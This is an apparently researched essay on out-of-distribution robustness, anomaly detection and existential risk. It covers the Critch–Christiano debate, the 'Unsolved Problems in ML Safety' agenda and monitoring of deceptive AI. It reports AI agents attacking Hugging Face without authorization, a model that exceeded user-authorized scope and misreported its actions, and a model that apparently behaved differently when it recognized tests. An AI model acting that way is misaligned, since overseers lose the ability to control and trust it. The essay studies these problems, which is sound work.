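In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Critch explained how the confusion arose. He said that around 2015 and 2016, people who worried about extinction began using "AI safety" as a euphemism, because it was hard to talk about bad outcomes in computer science at all. By 2020 he had often heard people claim that self-driving car navigation was not really AI safety. He thought "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had captured the ordinary meaning of safety very well, as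 preventing harm that happens at a particular time and place. He suggested reading the paper while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and said it would still make perfect sense.

Critch expected that extinction, if it happened, would come mainly from externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction. Someone who takes a flight gets the whole benefit but bears only a tiny share of the damage from its pollution. Similarly, many companies could each run AI systems that did what their owners wanted, and the combined effects could still destroy the conditions people need to live. Making the systems more robust would not prevent this, because none of them would be malfunctioning.

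### The case for a low score

Critch's best-known argument is about commercial incentives. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he accepted that anything meant to stay safe in a changing world has to be robust. For example, a car trained in dry weather should notice rain and either pull over or learn to drive in it. But on whether robustness research was especially useful against existential risk, he said, "Frankly, not at all." He saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about robustness, so he thought one more researcher's ideas would add little.

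Other researchers also describe robustness as a commercial problem. In *A.I. Robustness* (2022), Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues call a lack of robustness a key obstacle to the large-scale adoption of AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors answered the argument from incentives in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" a year after Critch's post.

Research that companies are eager to pay for could still make the world safer, so Critch argued separately that progress on robustness does little good. His first reason was that companies would mostly use the progress to deploy more AI sooner. His second was that researchers in the area seldom think at length about society and human values, so they tend not to see the consequences of what they help build. Christiano called the second reason plausible but could not tell which consequences Critch had in mind. He disputed the first.

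### Two models of a release decision

Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, and Critch confirmed that this was more or less his view. Suppose a company will release its system at 99% reliability, and the system is now 90% reliable and gains one percentage point a year. The company will release it in nine years. If researchers add two points at the start, the company will release it in seven. The system is 99% reliable at release either way, so the research only makes the release two years earlier.

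Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose the same system also scores 60 for speed, both scores rise by a point a year, and the company releases it when they add up to 160. Without the research, the release comes after five years, with scores of 95 for reliability and 65 for speed. If the research adds two points of reliability at the start, the total reaches 160 after four years, with scores of 96 and 64. The system launches a year earlier, but it fails on 4% of tasks instead of 5%. In effect, the company keeps one of the two extra points of reliability and trades the other for an earlier launch of a slightly slower product.

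Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. The disagreement is therefore one of degree. Suppose the company gives reliability nine times as much weight as speed and sets the launch threshold at 920, which the original system would again reach after five years (9 × 95 + 65 = 920). Adding two points of reliability at the start now brings the launch forward by 1.8 years, and the system is released at 95.2% reliability instead of 95%. Only a tenth of the improvement reaches customers, which is close to Critch's prediction.

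| Release rule | Without the research | With two extra points of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 99 | Year 9, reliability 99 | Year 7, reliability 99 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 160 | Year 5, reliability 95 | Year 4, reliability 96 |
| Nine times reliability plus speed reaches 920 | Year 5, reliability 95 | Year 3.2, reliability 95.2 |
| Fixed launch in year 5 | Reliability 95 | Reliability 97 |

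The last row shows a possibility that neither of them raised. A company that must match a rival's launch may have no choice about its release date, in which case all of the improvement reaches customers. Robustness research would therefore do the most for product safety when companies are racing.

An earlier release matters for existential risk if it leaves governments less time to prepare. Critch made this argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what a person or institution wants. He thought progress on alignment would speed up deployment and leave less time for international treaties. But he told Christiano that he did not want people to fear robustness research for this reason, only to recognize that it had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate.

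Critch held a similar view four years later. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he wrote that no area of technical research, including safety and alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of who applies it. He argued that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development because companies immediately use them to ship products. He did not think faster development was always worse, and said he was happy that OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public quickly, since it helped people understand what AI could do.

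### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

If Critch is right, one would expect companies to hold back any system that falls below some level of reliability, whatever its other strengths. A discovery about robustness would then lead to earlier launches, while released systems stayed about as reliable as before. If Christiano is right, one would expect companies to sometimes accept lower reliability in exchange for speed, price or ability, and part of the benefit of any discovery would be more reliable products.

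OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra seems at first to support Critch. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model gave up less often on hard tasks than earlier ones, but it was worse at staying within what users had authorized and at telling them what it had done. The gains did not make up for these faults. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI held it back even though Anthropic released a new model the same day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that release and says OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later releases.

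However, Christiano's rule can also stop a release. If the previous model scored 95 for reliability and 65 for speed, and a new one scores 88 and 70, the total falls from 160 to 158 and the company waits. Jain, quoted in News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), described a "tradeoff" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. The case is also only indirect evidence about robustness research, because it shows that OpenAI will hold back a model over its behavior, but not what would have happened if researchers had known more about distributional shift.

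GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, is a closer test. OpenAI reported that new training techniques had made it significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If companies always released at the same level of robustness, the new techniques should only have brought the launch forward. But OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had delayed the launch by some weeks, partly to make sure the model was safe.

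This doesn't refute Critch if the required level rises with the danger. Astra was the first model that OpenAI considered potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* that its safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". On this version of Critch's model, robustness research lets a company release models with more dangerous abilities, and the extra robustness only offsets the added danger.

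Companies can also lower their requirements. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies also do not set a minimum standard for every kind of reliability. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that companies have released some new models whose confidence was a worse guide to their errors than that of older models.

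These cases suggest that OpenAI sets minimum standards for a few dangerous behaviors and trades off most other qualities. Critch's model better fits the dangerous behaviors, and Christiano's better fits the other qualities. But the record is short, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said Astra's slowdown might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. Nobody can observe when the same model would have come out without the research, or how reliable it would have been.

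### Properties that developers can test only in training

Christiano's second objection concerned a scenario in which AI systems perform some important operation a million times, such as making a consequential decision or upgrading another AI system. Critch had pointed out that to be just 55% sure that none of these operations causes a disaster, each one must be about 99.99994% safe, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. He asked how anyone could know that an operation that had been safe a thousand times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times in a changing one. He thought OOD robustness had educational value mainly because researchers could learn from it how to approach this question.

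Christiano replied that the question is basically the goal of OOD robustness research. Developers want a system to have some property, such as never acting without permission. They can check for the property and correct the system during training, but they need the property to hold afterward in situations they haven't checked. He said many people believe that much of the expected harm from AI will come from behavior that developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training. If so, making good behavior carry over to new situations is a large part of making AI safe.

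The CoinRun agent fits this description, because anyone could see that running past the coin was a mistake, but the situation never came up in training. Robustness research won't help when people can't recognize bad behavior even in training, as when an AI system proposes a plan too complicated for them to judge. Christiano suggested that Critch might think recognizing bad behavior is the harder problem, or that each property needs its own solution. Critch's reply covered only release decisions, not this point.

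Christiano makes a good case that the problem matters for existential risk, but this doesn't show that most research on OOD robustness helps solve it. By 2020 much of that research consisted of benchmarks for image classifiers. Critch was scoring the existing field, so his low score and Christiano's defense of the problem could both be right.

The problem was still open in September 2026. OpenAI wrote in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the evidence that the model could sometimes tell when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test creates a distributional shift between testing and use, even if the tasks are identical.

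### How far incentives go

Shah argued that robustness research could be useful even on Critch's account of how technical work helps. Critch thought technical work helped mainly by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI systems to have properties such as fairness. Companies find it harder to dismiss a demand as unrealistic if researchers have shown how to meet it. Shah pointed out that developers first have to work out which behaviors satisfy the demand and train the system to produce them, and then make sure it does so in every situation. The second step is OOD robustness. He expected this approach to work within a decade for some demands, such as that language systems should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

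Shah agreed with Critch that companies had strong reasons to make their systems do what people want. This was the main reason he put the chance of an existentially bad failure of this kind at only 10% if nobody made a special effort for the sake of the long-term future. He disagreed with Critch's ranking of the problems because he was much more optimistic that governance would turn out well by default. Someone who accepts Shah's estimate can agree that companies will do most of the work of preventing such a failure and still think it very important to reduce the remaining 10% risk.

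The argument from incentives also holds only if the reliability customers will pay for is enough to prevent a catastrophe. A system released at 99% reliability will fail about 10,000 times in a million operations, while one with the 99.99994% reliability in Critch's example will fail less than once on average. Nisan, another commenter on Critch's post, made a similar point about alignment. Nisan would have accepted Critch's argument if products that passed a company's internal review and did not immediately provoke lawsuits were also safe enough not to end the world, but thought they would not be.

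David Krueger, who had written a long report with Critch on AI research and existential safety earlier in 2020, later described how partial success in alignment could make things worse. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, called this problem a "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system isn't useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. A somewhat better one is still untrustworthy, but companies deploy it because it is very profitable. He imagined a system that earns its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and almost all of the risk falls on people who get none of the money.

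Krueger was talking about alignment, but the same could happen with robustness. Robustness research could increase the danger if it makes a useless system profitable, and would reduce it if it makes a profitable system trustworthy. Companies have a strong incentive to pay for the first kind of research and a much weaker one to pay for the second. This supports Critch's view that general progress on robustness mostly serves deployment, but it also means that companies are likely to neglect the research that makes systems trustworthy.

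### Dietterich's robust organizations

Critch recommended only one paper in this area as valuable for existential safety, by Thomas Dietterich, and noted that it wasn't really about OOD robustness. The paper had only eight citations at the time. Critch praised Dietterich for trying to draw attention to the robustness of human institutions, and knew of little other work on the subject.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, started from the fact that a human organization deploys every AI system. He drew on studies of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grids that avoid accidents. Their staff assume there are kinds of failure they haven't seen, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for any odd event and keep a small group monitoring whether the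 system behaves as its inputs would predict. They also practice improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

Dietterich wanted AI systems to take part in this work by checking themselves, their surroundings and their human colleagues for anomalies. He also proposed that an AI system should be able to stop operations if it detected overconfidence or complacency in the team. That is hard to reconcile with keeping people in control of AI, because a faulty system could stop a competent team from operating.

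Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it can't be reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of all alarms. He thought a police force could handle this by having staff check every alarm. The same detector would be dangerous for an officer with a body camera facing someone believed to be armed, because the officer would have no time to check. A more robust classifier would raise fewer false alarms, but the officer would still be unable to deal with those that remained.

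Researchers have since applied similar ideas to AI agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues for this in its title. An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why the organization around a system matters. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorization, and Fortune reports that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The company then paused the training of new models for two weeks and added more monitoring. According to Asianet Newsable, its upgraded software is designed to flag abnormal agent behavior within 15 minutes.

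## Robustness and monitoring in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", 2021 to 2022

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) revised the 2016 agenda in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, ten months after Critch's post. They kept robustness as a safety problem but redefined it as resilience to rare, extreme or hostile events, and they moved anomaly detection to its own heading. They also argued that commercial incentives produce only part of the robustness that high-stakes systems need.

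Dan Hendrycks, a PhD student at Berkeley, had co-written the detection baseline, outlier exposure and ImageNet-C. Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation both supported him with fellowships. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google, and the other two authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The four defined safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They sorted it under four headings:

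| Heading | Aim |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events |
| Monitoring | Detect malicious use, check a model's predictions and discover unexpected abilities |
| Alignment | Build models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify |
| External safety (also "systemic safety") | Use machine learning against dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks |

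### What changed after 2016

In 2016, the problem of distributional shift included both performing well on unfamiliar data and noticing poor performance. Hendrycks and colleagues separated the two. They reframed performing well as robustness to "Black Swans", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for rare, high-impact events that almost nobody expects, and put noticing poor performance under monitoring, as anomaly detection and calibration.

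Monitoring also covered deliberate harm, whereas the 2016 agenda had been about accidents. Anyone using a model for social manipulation, weapons research or cyberattacks would have a reason to try new methods, because developers can recognize familiar misuse more easily. An anomaly detector might catch misuse that a list of known methods would miss. It could then trigger a safe fallback and refer the case to a person.

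Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to spend less time on "mild" shifts, which reduce accuracy slightly, and more on "wild" ones, which reduce it a lot. They also wanted robustness research to cover agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. This grouped goal misgeneralization with ordinary robustness, although research on the two had developed mostly separately.

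### Long tails and the Flash Crash

In a long-tailed distribution, many kinds of events are individually rare but common in total. Hendrycks and colleagues used the example of stop signs, which may lean, be partly hidden or appear on an LED display. Drivers should ignore some stop signs, such as one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer.

Suppose 90% of stop signs look normal and the other 10% belong to 1,000 odd kinds, each making up one sign in 10,000. A company that collects 10,000 signs at random will miss about 37% of the odd kinds, so 3.7% of the signs its cars encounter will be of a kind missing from the data. If there are 10,000 odd kinds, each a tenth as common, the same size dataset will miss about 90% of them, and the share of unfamiliar signs will rise to 9%. The company would need ten times as much data to bring that share back to 3.7%.

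The term "long tail" can also refer to the size of the harm. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and then to the effects of their own trades. Shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, though they recovered most of it the same day.

In such a feedback loop, if every 1% fall in prices makes the programs sell enough to cause another 0.5% fall, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2% (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If every 1% fall causes a further 0.9% fall, the total is 10%. If it causes a further fall of 1% or more, prices keep falling until something interrupts the trading. A test of one program on past prices would not reveal this danger, because the programs create the distributional shift themselves by reacting to each other's sales.

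Hendrycks and colleagues expected future systems to work in larger and more connected environments, with more feedback loops and more extreme events. They thought human-level robustness would not be enough, since even groups of people had coped badly with extreme events such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

### Research on withstanding hazards

For rare events, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed simulated environments in which random shocks permanently change the conditions, or in which a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Researchers could also collect or generate highly unusual training data. Because nobody can anticipate everything, models would have to keep adapting after deployment, and an attacker could exploit this by feeding them misleading data.

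Most research on adversarial robustness dealt with attacks that change an image only slightly. In a common version, the attacker can change each pixel's brightness by at most a small fixed amount. This limit makes the problem easy to define, but many real attackers have no reason to respect it. Malware, for example, only has to get past the detector and doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image.

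Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggested studying visible attacks and attacks the defender doesn't know in advance. Defenders could also use advantages that the standard tests left out. For example, a car with several cameras can check whether their images agree. The agenda suggested that training against deliberate worst cases might also prepare systems for ones that arise by chance.

### Research on noticing hazards

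"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" took its model of monitoring from high-reliability organizations, which run things like power plants and aircraft carriers while avoiding accidents. Dietterich had discussed these organizations in 2018, and he gave feedback on the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues thought such organizations might one day operate powerful machine learning systems and would need anomaly detectors to warn them of hazards. Too many false warnings lead to alarm fatigue, where operators stop trusting the detector, as Axelsson had feared would happen in computer security.

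One proposed remedy was triage, a step that separates dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. The detector in the earlier example raised 5,090 alarms, of which only 95 were real. If a triage program dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 335 alarms would remain, and roughly a quarter of them would be real. But the program would also discard nine or ten of the real anomalies.

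Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted detectors to show where an anomaly came from and to be tested in realistic settings such as network intrusion and biosafety. They thought the main difficulty was finding internal features that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. Even random noise could still fool detectors for large images.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treated calibration as part of monitoring because people need to know when to override a model. The greater challenge, as in 2016, was calibration on data unlike the training data. A new idea was for models to explain their uncertainty in words. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance if a second event happens and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the second event has a 50% chance can work out an overall chance of 42.5%, and can update it after learning whether the second event happened.

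For the other problems, the agenda's proposals included the following:

| Problem | Proposed research |
|---|---|
| Honest outputs | Catch inconsistent answers and train models to avoid falsehoods |
| Backdoors, or hidden behavior that an attacker plants during training | Hold contests between people who plant backdoors and people who search for them |
| Unexpected dangerous abilities | Scan new models for them, and plant known ones to test the scans |
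| Learning human values | Model wellbeing and fairness instead of clicks |
| Acting on those values | Test agents on ethical dilemmas in simulated environments |
| Gaming of imperfect objectives | Make learned objectives resist attack, and use anomaly detectors to spot gaming |
| Clarifying values | Build systems that can reason about moral philosophy |
| Unintended consequences | Train agents to prefer actions that people can reverse |
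| Cybersecurity | Detect intruders and repair insecure code |
| Decisions by leaders | Forecast events and point out neglected questions |

### The argument about incentives

Critch had argued that companies would work on robustness without outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted part of this, writing that there are incentives to make systems "partly robust", but that these tend not to extend to long-tail events outside past experience. They gave no data for this claim, and the only work they cited in that sentence is a 1998 publication on preparing buildings for earthquakes.

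There is still a good economic reason to expect such a gap. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a system with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. A $20 million-a-year precaution that removes the danger would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Customers can't easily correct this, because a company that ignores the danger has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without the disaster.

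The examples support the claim to different degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to Tesla, which had trained on petabytes of driving data and still had trouble with rare road situations. This shows that the problem is hard, but also that a company was spending heavily on rare situations. Carmakers have a commercial reason to do so, because misread stop signs cause crashes that hurt sales and lead to lawsuits. The Flash Crash supports the claim better, because the harm spread far beyond the firms whose programs were trading.

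Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut fits the claim about past experience more closely, because the requests had worked in smaller outages. But the company could have imagined a large outage, and the publicity afterwards gave it a reason to prepare for the next one. Such incentives work best when a company survives its first failure and can learn from it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cited the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing accepted unsafe design choices to keep up with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. This is strong evidence that competition can weaken safety even in an industry where customers care a great deal about it. It is weaker evidence about unprecedented events, since Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the crashes to shortcuts and to pressure on inspectors.

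The claim is therefore plausible for disasters that would mostly harm other people, and weaker for rare product failures. It answers Critch's point that companies will do the research anyway, but not his other argument, that they will use progress on robustness to release systems sooner. The agenda aimed to reduce the pressure to take shortcuts by making safety methods cheaper, but a company could also use the savings to launch earlier.

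### The 2022 texts and the risk formula

Hendrycks returned to the same problems in 2022 in two texts about existential risk, or "x-risk". Hendrycks and a co-author published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. They explained that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers, introduced concepts from safety engineering and applied them to research papers.

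Their starting point was a formula for the risk from a given source of danger:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so the formula can't be used to calculate a probability. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by being far from houses, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika matched the factors to kinds of AI research. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can affect all three.

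An extended version divides the product by the ability to cope with an accident. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, that ability might be zero, which would make the risk "limitlessly great". Dividing by zero conveys that recovery would be impossible, but it can't be used to compare one existential risk with another.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. They argued that extra nines keep their value when the failure would be existential, and this helps explain why a company might stop too early. The table compares a product's errors with the expected wait for a catastrophe that strikes at a constant yearly rate:

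| Nines | Product errors in 10,000 uses | Average wait if this is the yearly reliability against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (99%) | 100 | 100 years |
| 3 (99.9%) | 10 | 1,000 years |
| 4 (99.99%) | 1 | 10,000 years |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% spares customers 90 errors, and raising it to 99.99% spares them only nine more. The same two improvements lengthen the expected wait by 900 years and then by another 9,000. Each added nine therefore gives customers less reason to pay for reliability, even as its value to humanity grows.

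This argument holds only if there is no other source of catastrophe. If other causes add a constant yearly risk of 1%, the third nine raises the average wait for a catastrophe from about 50 years to 91, and the fourth raises it only to 99. Beyond some point, donors would do better to fund work on the other causes.

### Ratings and a missing problem

The 2021 paper has an appendix that rates each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress more research would bring. Both 2022 texts repeat the exercise. The table gives the ratings in that order, with those of the forum post for 2022:

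| Problem | 2021 agenda | 2022 forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to rare, extreme events | 2, 2, 2 | Not listed |
| Adversarial robustness | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Calibration | 3, 2, 2 (rated together with honesty) | 2, 1, 2 |

Anomaly detection got the highest rating for importance each time because it could help with many different dangers. Adversarial robustness was less neglected. Hendrycks and his co-author noted that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had just over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had over 10,000. They thought progress was even slower on anomaly detection than on adversarial robustness, perhaps because the field was smaller. The 2021 agenda had given anomaly detection three dots for tractability, meaning there was "obvious low-hanging fruit".

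The most striking difference is that neither 2022 text gives robustness to rare events a section or a rating, even though it was the direct successor of the 2016 problem of distributional shift. Both texts still mention Black Swans, but neither explains the omission.

One possible reason is that Hendrycks and his co-author wanted their list to include only problems that researchers could study without also making AI more capable. Many methods that help a model in unfamiliar situations, such as training on more varied data, also make it better at ordinary tasks. If so, the hardest robustness work to recommend to people worried about extinction was the work with the clearest commercial value.

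### The catastrophes that the research might prevent

For anomaly detection, Hendrycks and his co-author imagined a "watchdog" that detects rogue AI systems early enough for people to stop them. It might flag a system that is deceiving its operators or suddenly shows a new ability, and it could block any action without precedent. They also imagined detectors for dangers from outside the AI system, which could scan hospitals for engineered germs or look for early signs of a technology that could destroy civilization.

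These tasks differ greatly from telling photographs of animals from photographs of scenes. A watchdog would have to recognize which of the many new things a capable system does are dangerous, and the system might be trying to look normal. The 2022 post listed adversarial anomaly detection, where someone tries to evade the detector, as one of the more neglected parts of the field.

In the scenario for adversarial robustness, developers might train one network to score plans by how well they fit human values, then have a second system search for the plan with the highest score. The second system has an incentive to find mistakes in the scoring, much as an attacker looks for an image that fools a classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that if gaming the score became difficult enough, the second system would have to pursue what the developers intended.

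Suppose the best genuine plan scores 90, and one plan in a million is harmful but scores 95 by mistake. A system that considers 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. One that considers ten million will find about ten and choose one of them over the best genuine plan. A more powerful search makes the same scoring flaw more dangerous. Dietterich gave a similar warning about optimization in 2016.

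This is more clearly linked to catastrophe than the robustness of ordinary image classifiers is, because better general performance can make the search more dangerous. The link still rests on the assumption that methods for resisting small changes to images will lead to ways of protecting a measure of human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that the usual limits on changes to pixels might be irrelevant, but they hoped that the general method of training a model against an active attacker would carry over.

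### The claim that such work adds little capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought greater general capability could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A safety method that also makes models more capable would therefore have a mixed effect on safety. They called this gain in capability a "capabilities externality" and asked researchers to measure it.

Suppose a classifier correctly recognizes 70% of ordinary images and has an AUROC of 80% for detecting unfamiliar ones. One new method raises the AUROC to 86% and leaves accuracy at 70%. Another raises the AUROC to 86% and accuracy to 80%. The two methods would score equally on a detection benchmark, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would count only the first as a clear safety gain, since the second may just reflect general progress that would have happened anyway.

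They plotted the anomaly detection scores of ImageNet models against their accuracy. The two were correlated, but some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. Much of the research looks for better ways to compute an anomaly score from an already trained classifier, which leaves the classifier's abilities unchanged. The 2022 post also argued that even perfect accuracy on familiar images would not come close to solving anomaly detection.

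Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, usually makes an image classifier less accurate on normal images, so it is hard to argue that the method speeds up AI. But there were exceptions in language models. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve general capability. Researchers later tested the claim across many more benchmarks.

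Robustness methods that do little to improve capabilities may go unused, and so protect nobody. Hendrycks and Mazeika reported that most real-world image classifiers did not use adversarial training, because it reduced accuracy, took more computing power and was harder to implement. They hoped further research would reduce these problems. The limited use of adversarial training supports the argument that companies won't pay for every kind of robustness.

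Accuracy also doesn't fully measure how research affects the speed of AI development. A detector might leave a model's accuracy unchanged but still lead a company to release the model a year earlier. Critch's objection to robustness research was about this effect, which a plot of accuracy against AUROC cannot show.

### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and his co-author listed criticisms of each problem, without necessarily agreeing with them. The most serious one for anomaly detection was that a warning would come too late: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." They did not answer it directly, but elsewhere they called early detection crucial and asked for detectors with "substantial lead time".

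Whether a warning helps depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible. OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026 and could still pause training and add monitoring. A week would be far too long if a system could put itself beyond human control in an hour. The objection therefore limits when detection can help, but doesn't make it useless.

Another criticism was that detecting deception doesn't make a system honest. Safety engineers generally prefer removing a danger to guarding against it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's idea of using several layers of defense, each of which may catch what another misses, partly answers this criticism. The layers help less if they share a weakness. For example, several detectors that read a network's internal features may all fail if those features leave out what matters, as they apparently did in CoinRun.

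Critics might also say that more intelligent models will detect anomalies easily, so nobody needs to work on the problem now. The forum post argued that even a superintelligence could hardly detect every Black Swan and every new kind of malicious act immediately. That is true, but immediate detection of every case is a very high standard. The case for early research depends on whether it would still improve detection once models are more capable.

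Better detectors could also help a dictatorship find dissidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika mentioned this risk twice in their analysis of outlier exposure but thought the benefits outweighed it, though they didn't estimate either. They answered the objection that training a detector on known dangers can work better than looking for anomalies by saying that some dangers will always be unknown in advance.

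The listed criticisms of adversarial robustness received no direct replies. One was that most of the field studied a few kinds of small change to images, and little of what it learned had carried over to text. The authors largely agreed, since their own agenda called for studying a broader range of attacks. A more speculative objection was that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other would necessarily cooperate against people. If so, making the scoring system harder to fool would not help, because it would willingly cooperate with the system it was scoring.

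Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the worry that safety research could create false confidence and lead companies to deploy systems earlier. They answered that many companies had no credible safety effort at the time, and that the field should guard against a false sense of security later. This answer was more reassuring in 2022 than in later years, when leading companies had safety teams and used test results to justify releases.

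### One rationale for academics and another for existential risk

The evidence is mixed on whether the 2021 paper hid its real purpose, as the explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum could suggest. Hendrycks alone wrote the post, so it can't establish the motives of his three coauthors. One of them, Steinhardt, had written publicly about catastrophic risk in 2015. The paper also discussed deceptive and power-seeking systems, and its importance ratings depended on whether progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes". That phrase was a milder way of expressing nearly the same idea as existential risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika defined as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's potential.

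Researchers have good reasons to give different readers different arguments for the same work. An academic who doubts that AI could cause extinction may still want a detector that works in hospitals, and the motive for building the detector doesn't affect its AUROC. Hendrycks and colleagues expected some of their problems to prove less important than others. They thought success would depend on having "a large and capable research community", and a paper that put extinction first might have attracted fewer people to it.

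Researchers can't aim well at a goal they don't know about. Someone who read only the 2021 agenda could reasonably spend years on rare road scenes, which the 2022 lists left out. Someone who thought the purpose was reliability would have little reason to work on detecting deceptive systems rather than faulty parts in a factory. Academics who never saw the argument about existential risk also couldn't criticize it, although experts in detection were well placed to judge whether better image benchmarks would lead to an AI watchdog.

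Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide was partly a remedy. It presented the argument about existential risk in an academic paper, described that risk as often considered unlikely, and included a questionnaire on which researchers could explain how their work might reduce it. The questionnaire also covers how the work might speed up AI or make matters worse.

The completed example for outlier exposure shows how much the rationale for a method could change while the research stayed the same. In 2018, the method's inventors, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, wanted a deployed system to flag unusual inputs or act more cautiously. Two of them filled in the 2022 form, which describes the same method as a possible defense against rogue actors with weapons of mass destruction and against AI systems that hide their intentions. The form reports no new experiment on either danger.

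## Robustness and anomaly detection in language models, 2022 to 2026

A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes has a fairly clear boundary around its training data, but a language model trained on much of the internet does not. To check for a distributional shift, developers need to know something about both the training data and the data in use. Nobody can describe everything in trillions of words of text, and a request can be new even if all its parts are familiar. Probably no web page explains Bolivian tax law as a sea shanty, but a model trained on plenty of text about both can write such a song.

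To judge whether a situation is new to a language model, researchers usually compare it with something smaller than the model's whole training text. Those who study a model's values use the examples that taught it how to behave, and those who build anomaly detectors use a small set of inputs on which they trust the model. Researchers can also test whether robustness scores rise as models become more capable, without defining which inputs count as unfamiliar.

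### Measuring capability in "Safetywashing"

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika asked researchers to check whether their safety methods also made models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test to which both contributed, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, get higher safety scores and present ordinary progress as safety research, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

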